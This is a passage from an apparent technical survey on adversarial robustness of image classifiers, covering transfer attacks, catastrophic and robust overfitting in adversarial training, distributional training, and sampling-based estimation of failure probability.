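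Their remedy comes from ordinary training, where developers randomly crop and resize images to reduce overfitting. At each step, the attack resizes and pads the image at random with probability one half before computing the gradient. The same operation had failed as a defence in the re-tests by Athalye and colleagues. An attacker can also average over several source models. With $K$ models and a random transformation $t$, the combined objective is

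$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,J(\theta_k,\; t(x+\delta),\; y)\,\big].$$

A change that exploits a peculiarity of one model, or of one exact position of the image, scores poorly on this average.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255, four times what RobustBench allows on ImageNet. The attacks in the table use ResNet-50 as the source, except one, which averages over ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks, including VGG-16. ViT and Swin are vision transformers. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations.

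| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| Momentum, random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| Momentum, four source networks | 99.4 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

Averaging over four source networks more than doubled the success of the momentum attack on both transformers, although all four were convolutional. OPS did even better with only one source. ViT's error rate ranged from 7.5% to 90.6% across attacks with the same source and budget, so a low transfer rate may only mean that the attack overfitted.

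These rates count every wrong answer, including images that the target misclassifies without any attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained model. Its error rate is close to 40% under the first three attacks, which suggests that most of those errors would occur without the attack. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every network classified correctly.

Targeted attacks transfer less well. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to combine, made ResNet-50 assign every image its target label, but it succeeded on 41.5% of images against ViT and 0.2% against the adversarially trained model.

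### Catastrophic overfitting to a single-step attack

Training against FGSM takes much less computation than training against PGD but, as Mądry and colleagues had found, it can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that this failure is sudden. The network first becomes fairly robust, then loses its robustness to PGD within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting.

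Small details of the training attack can affect whether overfitting happens. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, from tests with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
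| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

With a random start and a suitable step size, FGSM training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD, and lost less than 5 points of robust accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it was trained against FGSM. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have thought that the network had become much more robust.

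The collapse can happen because FGSM treats the loss as linear throughout the allowed region. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway to the edge of the region, and falls to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM jumps to the edge, where the loss is only 0.1, while PGD takes small steps and stops near the peak of 3. Training against FGSM lowers the loss only at the edge, so it does not lower the peak in between.

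To measure how close the loss was to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

This gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed.

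The same collapse happened in a network with one layer and four filters, where the cause was easier to see. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps because it gives the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to exactly plus or minus the budget, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They proposed instead that a random start makes the change shorter, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. For a step of size $\alpha$, the mean squared change per pixel is

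$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 10/255$, the typical change is therefore about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, and both runs used early stopping. Neither trick removes the underlying problem, and at a budget of 10/255 the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

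Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at large budgets, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure in training against one step of DeepFool. The common cause seems to be a weak search for adversarial examples during training.

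### Later explanations of the collapse

It is still unclear why a network that was robust an epoch earlier does not recover. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of a ResNet18 at short intervals during FGSM training. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The robust accuracy of a running average of the weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

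Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network. The FGSM training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about three-quarters of its robustness. The training loss therefore has almost no slope to move the weights back. A weak test can also miss the collapse, since accuracy under three small steps of PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing under ten steps.

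Pan's method replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's base training method collapsed without this reset, but none collapsed with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.5%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where Pan says the weights drift steadily and their average eventually drifts too. It therefore works only with a training method that already limits the drift.

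In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger pattern makes a network give a particular answer. They report that collapsed networks respond to triggers that work across images and differ between classes. The change FGSM makes to an image would then help the network identify the label, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM can rise so high. This account is compatible with the loss of linearity, which explains why FGSM misses the harmful changes.

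### Robust overfitting to the training images

Adversarial training can overfit even when the training attack is strong. Developers often train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on the test images falls after a certain point while it keeps rising on the training images, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table compares the best robust test accuracy during PGD training with the average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

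| Dataset and budget | Best (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the decline began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Lowering the rate more gradually only smoothed the curve and reduced its peak. Clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point between the best and final versions of the $\ell_\infty$ network, so a developer who checked only clean images would have missed the problem.

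A developer can detect catastrophic overfitting to FGSM by running PGD on the training images, but this test misses robust overfitting because a robustly overfitted network resists PGD on those images. One can also occur without the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that longer training with GradAlign slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images, with no sudden collapse.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of a ResNet18 that did best on them under attack. Its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the best version they could have picked by looking at the test set. The usual remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end:

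| Remedy | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 52.9 |
| Hiding a random patch of each image (cutout) | 51.2 |
| Blending pairs of images (mixup) | 50.9 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | 47.0 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | 44.8 |

Combining early stopping with extra photographs was the only approach that clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8% robust accuracy. Making the network larger raised both the best and the final robust accuracy, but the difference between the two remained.

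Early stopping also affects comparisons between earlier defences. Under the same attack, an early-stopped network trained with plain PGD had 56.8% robust accuracy, compared with 55.0% for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Much of the 9-point lead of TRADES over the model of Mądry and colleagues on RobustBench is therefore probably due to when each group stopped training.

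Researchers agree less on why robust overfitting happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that, in both robust and catastrophic overfitting, networks first learn features shared by several classes and later forget them. Its measure of shared features falls when robust accuracy collapses, but this does not show which causes the other. Memorising the training set is a simpler explanation and fits several results. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares lost its robustness as it fitted mislabelled images, and the record CIFAR-10 models were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, which left little opportunity to memorise any of them.

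### Defences that fit one norm or budget

A network can resist every attack within its training budget, even on new images, and still fail against attacks measured in another norm. An attacker limited by $\ell_2$ (straight-line) distance can put the whole change into one pixel value, so full protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 guarantees protection only against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is much larger, at 0.5.

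Training for one norm can also make a classifier weaker under another. In a linear classifier with weights $w$, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the score by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| \;\;(\ell_\infty), \qquad \epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2 \;\;(\ell_2), \qquad \epsilon\max_i|w_i| \;\;(\ell_1),$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Suppose one classifier gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 each, while another gives a single pixel a weight of 1. Both classify an image correctly with a margin of 0.2. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.03 can lower the first score by 0.3, which changes the answer, but the second by only 0.03. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 1 can lower the first score by 0.1 and the second by 1. Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes would favour the second classifier, which an $\ell_1$ attacker can easily fool.

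In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ track under all three norms. Averaged over the norms, their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. Under the worst norm for each model, it was 23.5 points lower, and $\ell_1$ attacks were consistently the most damaging. The gap between the average and the worst norm is therefore 11.2 points, although Talluri's abstract gives it as 23.5.

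The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. There is no natural way to match perturbation budgets across norms, and a larger $\ell_1$ budget would have made the models look worse. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ tests also relied on a few older attacks, such as DeepFool, which may have missed errors. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that Talluri also cites, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing.

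The same issue arises on a smaller scale when the norm is fixed and only the budget varies. Networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with shorter FGSM steps were somewhat robust to perturbations larger than those used in training, but less so than networks trained with PGD at the larger budget. Developers can train against several norms and budgets at once, but they still have to decide which perturbations to include.

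### NATTACK: searching with a distribution

Some researchers have tried to reduce overfitting by replacing the single worst change with a distribution of harmful changes around each input. The idea first served attackers. NATTACK, a black-box attack from 2019, adjusts the centre of a bell curve until samples from it fool the model:

1. Draw random vectors $u = \mu + \sigma r$, where $r$ is standard Gaussian noise, and convert each into an allowed change $\delta(u)$.
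2. Query the model to find the loss for each change.
3. Move the centre $\mu$ towards the samples with higher losses.
4. Stop when one of the samples changes the model's answer.

The third step needs no access to the model's gradient, because

$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(\theta, x+\delta(\mu+\sigma r), y)\big] = \frac1\sigma\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(\theta, x+\delta(\mu+\sigma r), y)\; r\big].$$

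If $r = 1$ gives a loss of 2 and $r = -1$ gives a loss of 1, the average of loss times $r$ is 0.5, so NATTACK moves the mean $\mu$ of its distribution in the positive direction. Because this update needs only loss values, the method is useful against defences that hide their gradients, although estimates from a limited number of samples are noisy. NATTACK uses the distribution only to search for one successful change and does not measure how common such changes are.

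### Adversarial distributional training

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, applied the idea to defence. They were concerned that networks fit the attack used in training. Feature scattering, one of the defences they tested, had 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD but 37.5% under an attack on its internal features. They therefore trained the network on samples from a harmful distribution $p$, learned separately for each image:

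$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big] + \lambda H(p)\Big\}\Big].$$

Every change drawn from $p$ must stay within the budget. The entropy $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}[\log p(\delta)]$ is larger when $p$ is more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Without the entropy term, the method turns back into ordinary adversarial training. An average can never exceed the largest value, so

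$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

and the distribution reaches this limit by putting all its probability on the worst change. Suppose there are only three allowed changes, with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Maximising the average loss puts 100% of the probability on the first change, although the second is nearly as harmful.

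With the entropy term, the best probabilities in this example are proportional to $e^{J/\lambda}$. The weight then determines how far the distribution spreads:

| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Loss 1.0 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% |

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly the pointwise worst case, and a very large one gives nearly uniform random changes. Dong and colleagues found that their networks generally became more robust as they raised $\lambda$, then less robust when it became too large.

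A distribution over all possible changes would be too complex to learn, so the method sets $\delta = \epsilon\tanh(u)$ and draws $u$ from a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for each pixel. Unlike NATTACK, it adjusts these parameters using the network's gradients, which makes the estimates less noisy. It takes 7 steps per image with 5 samples per step, so it is about five times slower than PGD training with the same number of steps. Faster versions train a second network to produce the distribution for any image.

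The learned distributions produced more varied samples than PGD but were hardly stronger as attacks. Their samples were 1.95 apart on average in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Against a PGD-trained network, they lowered accuracy to 49.97%, almost the same as the 50.03% under 20 steps of PGD. Any benefit to training must therefore come mainly from the variety of the samples.

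Against all the attacks combined, distributional training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.3% to 50.6%, with hardly any change in clean accuracy. It added 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on SVHN. With the early stopping and other settings of Rice and colleagues, its advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 2.3 points to 0.8 (55.0% against 54.2%). The second comparison used a larger network, but it suggests that much of the original gain came from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping does without extra computation.

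### Which problems come from attacking single points

Catastrophic overfitting is most closely connected to pointwise attacks, since the network has to be right only at the point the attack picks. The more direct cause is a search weak enough for the network to divert, because PGD training also uses one point per image and usually does not collapse, even when every perturbation is at its maximum size. Random perturbations drawn from a fixed distribution avoid this failure because the network's gradients do not affect where they land, but a learned distribution lacks this protection because its training follows those gradients.

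Attacks transfer poorly to other models because they are optimised against too few, whether the attacker looks for a single adversarial example or a distribution of them. Replacing the attacker with a fixed noise distribution removes this problem, but the test then no longer measures robustness to someone who searches for errors.

Robust overfitting could occur under any measure of robustness, because training always uses a finite set of images, but its severity may vary with the measure. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell by 8 points while clean accuracy rose slightly, so robustness might fall less under a less demanding measure. PRBench compares these generalisation gaps directly in training trials for probabilistic robustness.

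Changing the measure of robustness does not remove the dependence on a norm or budget. A network trained with Gaussian noise may still fail on blurred images, and one trained with a Wasserstein limit based on $\ell_\infty$ distance may still fail after a large change to a few pixels.

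## Estimating failure probability by sampling

Probabilistic robustness is one minus the failure probability $p(x)$, the chance that a change drawn from a chosen noise distribution $\omega$ makes the model misclassify the image $x$. For a whole distribution of inputs, a tester can report the average robustness or the share of inputs whose failure probability is within a tolerance $\kappa$:

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(x)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[p(x)\le\kappa\big].$$

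These two numbers can differ. Suppose that, under noise, one classifier always fails on one image in 1,000 and never on the others, while another fails once in 1,000 tries on every image. Both have an average robustness of 99.9%. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, 99.9% of images pass for the first classifier and none for the second. With a tolerance of 1%, every image passes for the second.

### Two early definitions

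Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, defined the failure probability for a single input. Their definition covers any failure that a tester can express as a number $s(x)$ reaching zero. For a classifier, $s$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one:

$$s(x) = \max_{i\ne y} z_i(x) - z_y(x).$$

A value of −5 means the right label leads by 5. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, $s$ could measure how close the network comes to ordering a dangerous turn. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) extended the measure from one input to the average over the input distribution.

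Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition without artificial noise. They draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the distribution $D$ of real inputs and consider only pairs within a distance $\delta$ of each other. The network is robust if its outputs for such pairs are nearly always close too:

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert \le k\lVert x'-x\rVert \;\Big|\; \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\delta\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

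Here $f$ returns a list of scores or probabilities instead of a label, $k$ limits how fast the output may change, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure. Changes that never occur in practice do not count against the network. However, nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, and two photographs drawn at random are almost never within a small pixel distance of each other. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but that choice is again artificial. They had not yet tested their method on real networks. Most later work follows Webb and colleagues.

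### The linear classifier under random noise

The linear cat classifier with 3,072 inputs shows how far apart the worst case and the typical case can be. Its margin was 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could lower the score by 1.74. Suppose instead that noise changes each input by an independent random amount, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its average. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and margin $m$, it gives

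$$p(x) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5^2}{2\,(8/255)^2}\right) \approx e^{-127} \approx 10^{-55}.$$

The true probability is even smaller. Some pixels raise the score and others lower it, so the standard deviation of the total is only 0.018, and the margin is 28 standard deviations. Someone who had tested a billion noisy copies every second since the Big Bang would not expect to have seen a failure.

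This is very good reassurance about noise that stays within the limit and changes each pixel independently, but not about an attacker, who needs to change each pixel's value by only 0.009 in the right direction. The calculation also does not cover larger noise, disturbances that change many pixels together, or photographs that the classifier already gets wrong.

### Plain sampling

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the obvious method is to draw $n$ noisy copies of the image and count the failures. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about one in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

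Estimating a small probability takes more samples than bounding it. With $n$ samples and a failure probability of $p$, the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) accordingly states, for engineering models, that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. For a single image, estimating a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes 100 million runs of the network.

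*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) describes plain sampling as the most robust method available, since it requires no assumptions about where the failures are.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a different distribution that produces failures more often. The tester then weights each failure by its probability under the original noise distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Mangal and colleagues planned to use this method after first computing a region that contains every possible failure. Webb and colleagues rejected it because it scales poorly to inputs with many dimensions.

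### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues instead adapted multi-level splitting, which Kahn and Harris had published in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. It breaks a rare event into a chain of events that are each fairly common. With thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s \ge L_k \,\big|\, s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

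*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the same idea under the engineers' name for it, subset simulation. The adaptive version picks the thresholds as it goes. For uniform noise, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the threshold at the value that the top tenth of the copies reach. If that value is above zero, use zero.
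3. Keep the copies that reach the threshold, and duplicate them at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each duplicate by many small random steps. Refuse any step that would take it below the threshold or outside the allowed noise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is zero, then multiply together the shares of copies that reached each threshold.

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million. The thresholds might be −6, −4.2, −2.8, −1.6, −0.7 and 0, with a tenth of the copies at each stage reaching the next threshold. The estimate is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million, even though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

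Step 4 takes nearly all the computation. With 1,000 steps per copy in each of five rounds, the example needs about 50 million runs of the network. If the steps made the copies fully independent, the typical error would be about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million runs to match that. The saving is modest at this probability but grows quickly for rarer events. At a probability of $10^{-12}$, splitting takes about 110 million runs for an error of roughly 10%, while plain sampling takes 100 trillion for the same error.

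If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the method and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A positive estimate proves that adversarial examples exist, because the method has found some, but an estimate of zero, like a failed attack, doesn't prove that there are none.

The method can also miss some failures when they lie in several separate regions. Early rounds keep the copies with the highest $s$, which may all lead to one region of errors, and discard copies that would have led to a larger region but have lower $s$ at first. The estimate would then be too low, and repeated runs might give similar values. *Niching Importance Sampling* addresses this weakness in sequential methods for engineering problems.

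### Accuracy and cost

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network small enough for exact verification. It has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties that the network should satisfy, exact methods had shown that 172 can fail and 328 cannot. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, usually in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes to draw 10 billion samples, and still found no failures for eight of the properties that fail most rarely. Where both methods found failures often enough to compare, their estimates agreed closely.

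They then used larger networks for images:

- For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting took a few minutes per estimate, compared with about 20 minutes for 5 billion plain samples. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as MNIST digits and needed more steps per copy for similar accuracy.
- For a DenseNet with about 2 million weights on CIFAR-100, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. Five million plain samples took about an hour.

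These estimates also matched plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare. For the rarest failures, the only check was whether the estimate converged as the number of steps rose, which would not reveal a failure region that every run had missed. Keeping too large a share of copies in each round biased the results.

At 5 to 15 minutes per image, testing the DenseNet on a full test set of 10,000 images would have taken one to three months on the hardware of the time. The tests therefore used a handful of images, and averaging over a whole population still took a lot of computation when failures were rare.

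### Samplers that use gradients

Small random steps explore thousands of dimensions slowly. Webb and colleagues suggested replacing them with steps that use the network's gradient, which back-propagation already provides. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) notes that gradient-based steps can also improve subset simulation in engineering.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, built an estimator of this kind. According to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves each sample like a ball rolling over a landscape. It gives the sample a random push and then lets it follow the slope for a while, so the sample travels much further than it would in a random step. A final accept-or-reject rule ensures that the samples follow the right distribution.

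Gradients help samplers for the same reason that they help attackers, so defences that hinder gradient-based attacks could also hinder gradient-guided sampling. If a network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, a gradient-guided sampler may explore no better than a random one. Splitting with random steps uses only the network's scores, not their gradients.

A tester often does not need the exact failure probability. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) instead test whether it is below a critical level. The test can stop once it has reached that level, without determining whether the probability is $10^{-20}$ or $10^{-40}$.

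### Bounds without samples

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoided sampling altogether by reducing a neural network to the linear example. Earlier verification methods had shown how to compute a linear function that is never above the network's margin anywhere within the budget. If the margin over a wrong label is at least $\mu + a\cdot\delta$ for every allowed change $\delta$, and $\mu$ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the linear function:

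$$\Pr\big[\text{the wrong label wins}\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2\lVert a\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

This requires noise independent between pixels, symmetric and within the budget. A separate version handles Gaussian noise, including noise correlated between pixels. The bound takes almost no extra computation, because the worst-case certificate already uses $\mu$ and $a$.

The table shows the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget that Weng and colleagues could certify, averaged over ten images. In the last two columns, the answer must stay the same under at least 99.99% and at least 5% of random changes, respectively. A name such as "2 × 20" gives the number of layers and the units in each.

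| Network | Worst case | 99.99% of changes | 5% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

Ignoring one change in 10,000 raised the certified budget by 79% on the smallest network but by only 11% to 16% on the CIFAR-10 networks. For the linear cat classifier, the same allowance would raise it from 0.009 to about 0.12, a factor of 13. The difference probably comes from the linear bounds, which must hold everywhere within the budget and get looser as it grows. The last column supports this explanation, since lowering the requirement from 99.99% to 5% hardly changes the result, so the randomness of the noise does not limit it. Sampling can give much less pessimistic answers for large networks, but without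 a proof.

### The case for measuring probability

The simplest argument for this measure is that it can distinguish between networks that get the same result on a worst-case test. Two networks may both have an adversarial example near every image, while one fails under noise once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a trillion. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody expects such a network to be free of adversarial examples, and it is probably too large to verify, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

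They also tracked an MNIST network during certified training with budgets of up to 0.1. Its failure probability under uniform noise fell at a noise limit of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method could not show either change because it ran out of memory at both limits.

Probabilities also fit the way engineers set safety targets. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* explains that standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial systems and DO-178C for aircraft software set acceptable risks according to how critical a system is. A system that runs continuously has a limit on failures per hour, and an emergency shutdown system has a limit on failures per demand, so harmful inputs can exist as long as they cause failures rarely enough.

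For example, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 108 million in 1,000 hours. If each picture gets fresh noise and every misreading counts as a failure, an average failure probability of about $10^{-8}$ per picture gives one expected failure in that time. A robustness of 99.99% would mean a failure about every six minutes.

A safety case needs much more than this calculation. The target applies to all errors, so a classifier that mislabels 5% of clean pictures misses it by a factor of millions, regardless of the noise. The average is also sensitive to rare bad images. If one picture in 100,000 fails half the time, the average is at least $5\times10^{-6}$. But a car that compares several pictures before braking may survive many single errors. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, and says the noise and the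 mix of inputs should match the operational profile, which is how often each situation arises in use. It describes combining these pieces rigorously as an open problem.

Finally, many disturbances arise without an attacker. Mangal and colleagues point out that disturbances of the same size are not equally likely, and that failing on one that rarely occurs may be acceptable.

### Attackers do not draw at random

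Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary. In that case, the relevant measure is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which a sampler may never find. A failure region can even have probability zero and still contain points an attacker can reach.

An attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries random changes needs about $1/p$ tries on average, where $p$ is the failure probability. With $p = 10^{-6}$, a million tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker with gradients often needs fewer than 100 steps, so the failure probability does not show how much effort a better attack takes.

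*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) objects more broadly that assuming a particular input distribution may be inappropriate for safety-critical applications. This is too strong as a general rule, since engineers accept such assumptions elsewhere when they have evidence for them. But it is a fair criticism of most experiments on image classifiers, which use uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient.

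### The answer depends on the noise

Independent pixel noise gives especially low failure probabilities. The linear classifier's failure probability was $10^{-55}$ because thousands of small changes cancelled out. Suppose that 70% of its weights are positive, and that a change in lighting shifts every pixel by the same random amount within 8/255. Each pixel's change has the same distribution as before, but the changes no longer cancel, and the classifier fails 14% of the time.

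Real changes to images are more like the second case. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists blur, rain and snow, changes in brightness and distortion during transmission, all of which alter neighbouring pixels together. It also describes a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that separates robustness to such corruption from robustness to deliberate attacks. A low failure rate under independent noise is not evidence of either kind of robustness.

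The tester can instead sample changes to the scene or camera, such as a random angle, shift or colour change, then apply them to the image and run the network. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* describes two methods from 2022 that use plain sampling of these semantic perturbations, with a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's, to bound the failure probability. Neither method needs access to the network's weights.

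The tester still has to choose a distribution, but now over a few quantities that people can measure, such as how far a manufacturer's mounted camera tilts. Nobody can estimate a joint distribution over 3,072 pixel values with any confidence. However, the result covers only the changes on the list, so a classifier that passes tests for rotation may still fail in fog.

### Learning a pessimistic noise distribution

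*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* offers another reply. If nobody knows the right noise, the tester can search a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible distributions for the one that does the most harm:

$$\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

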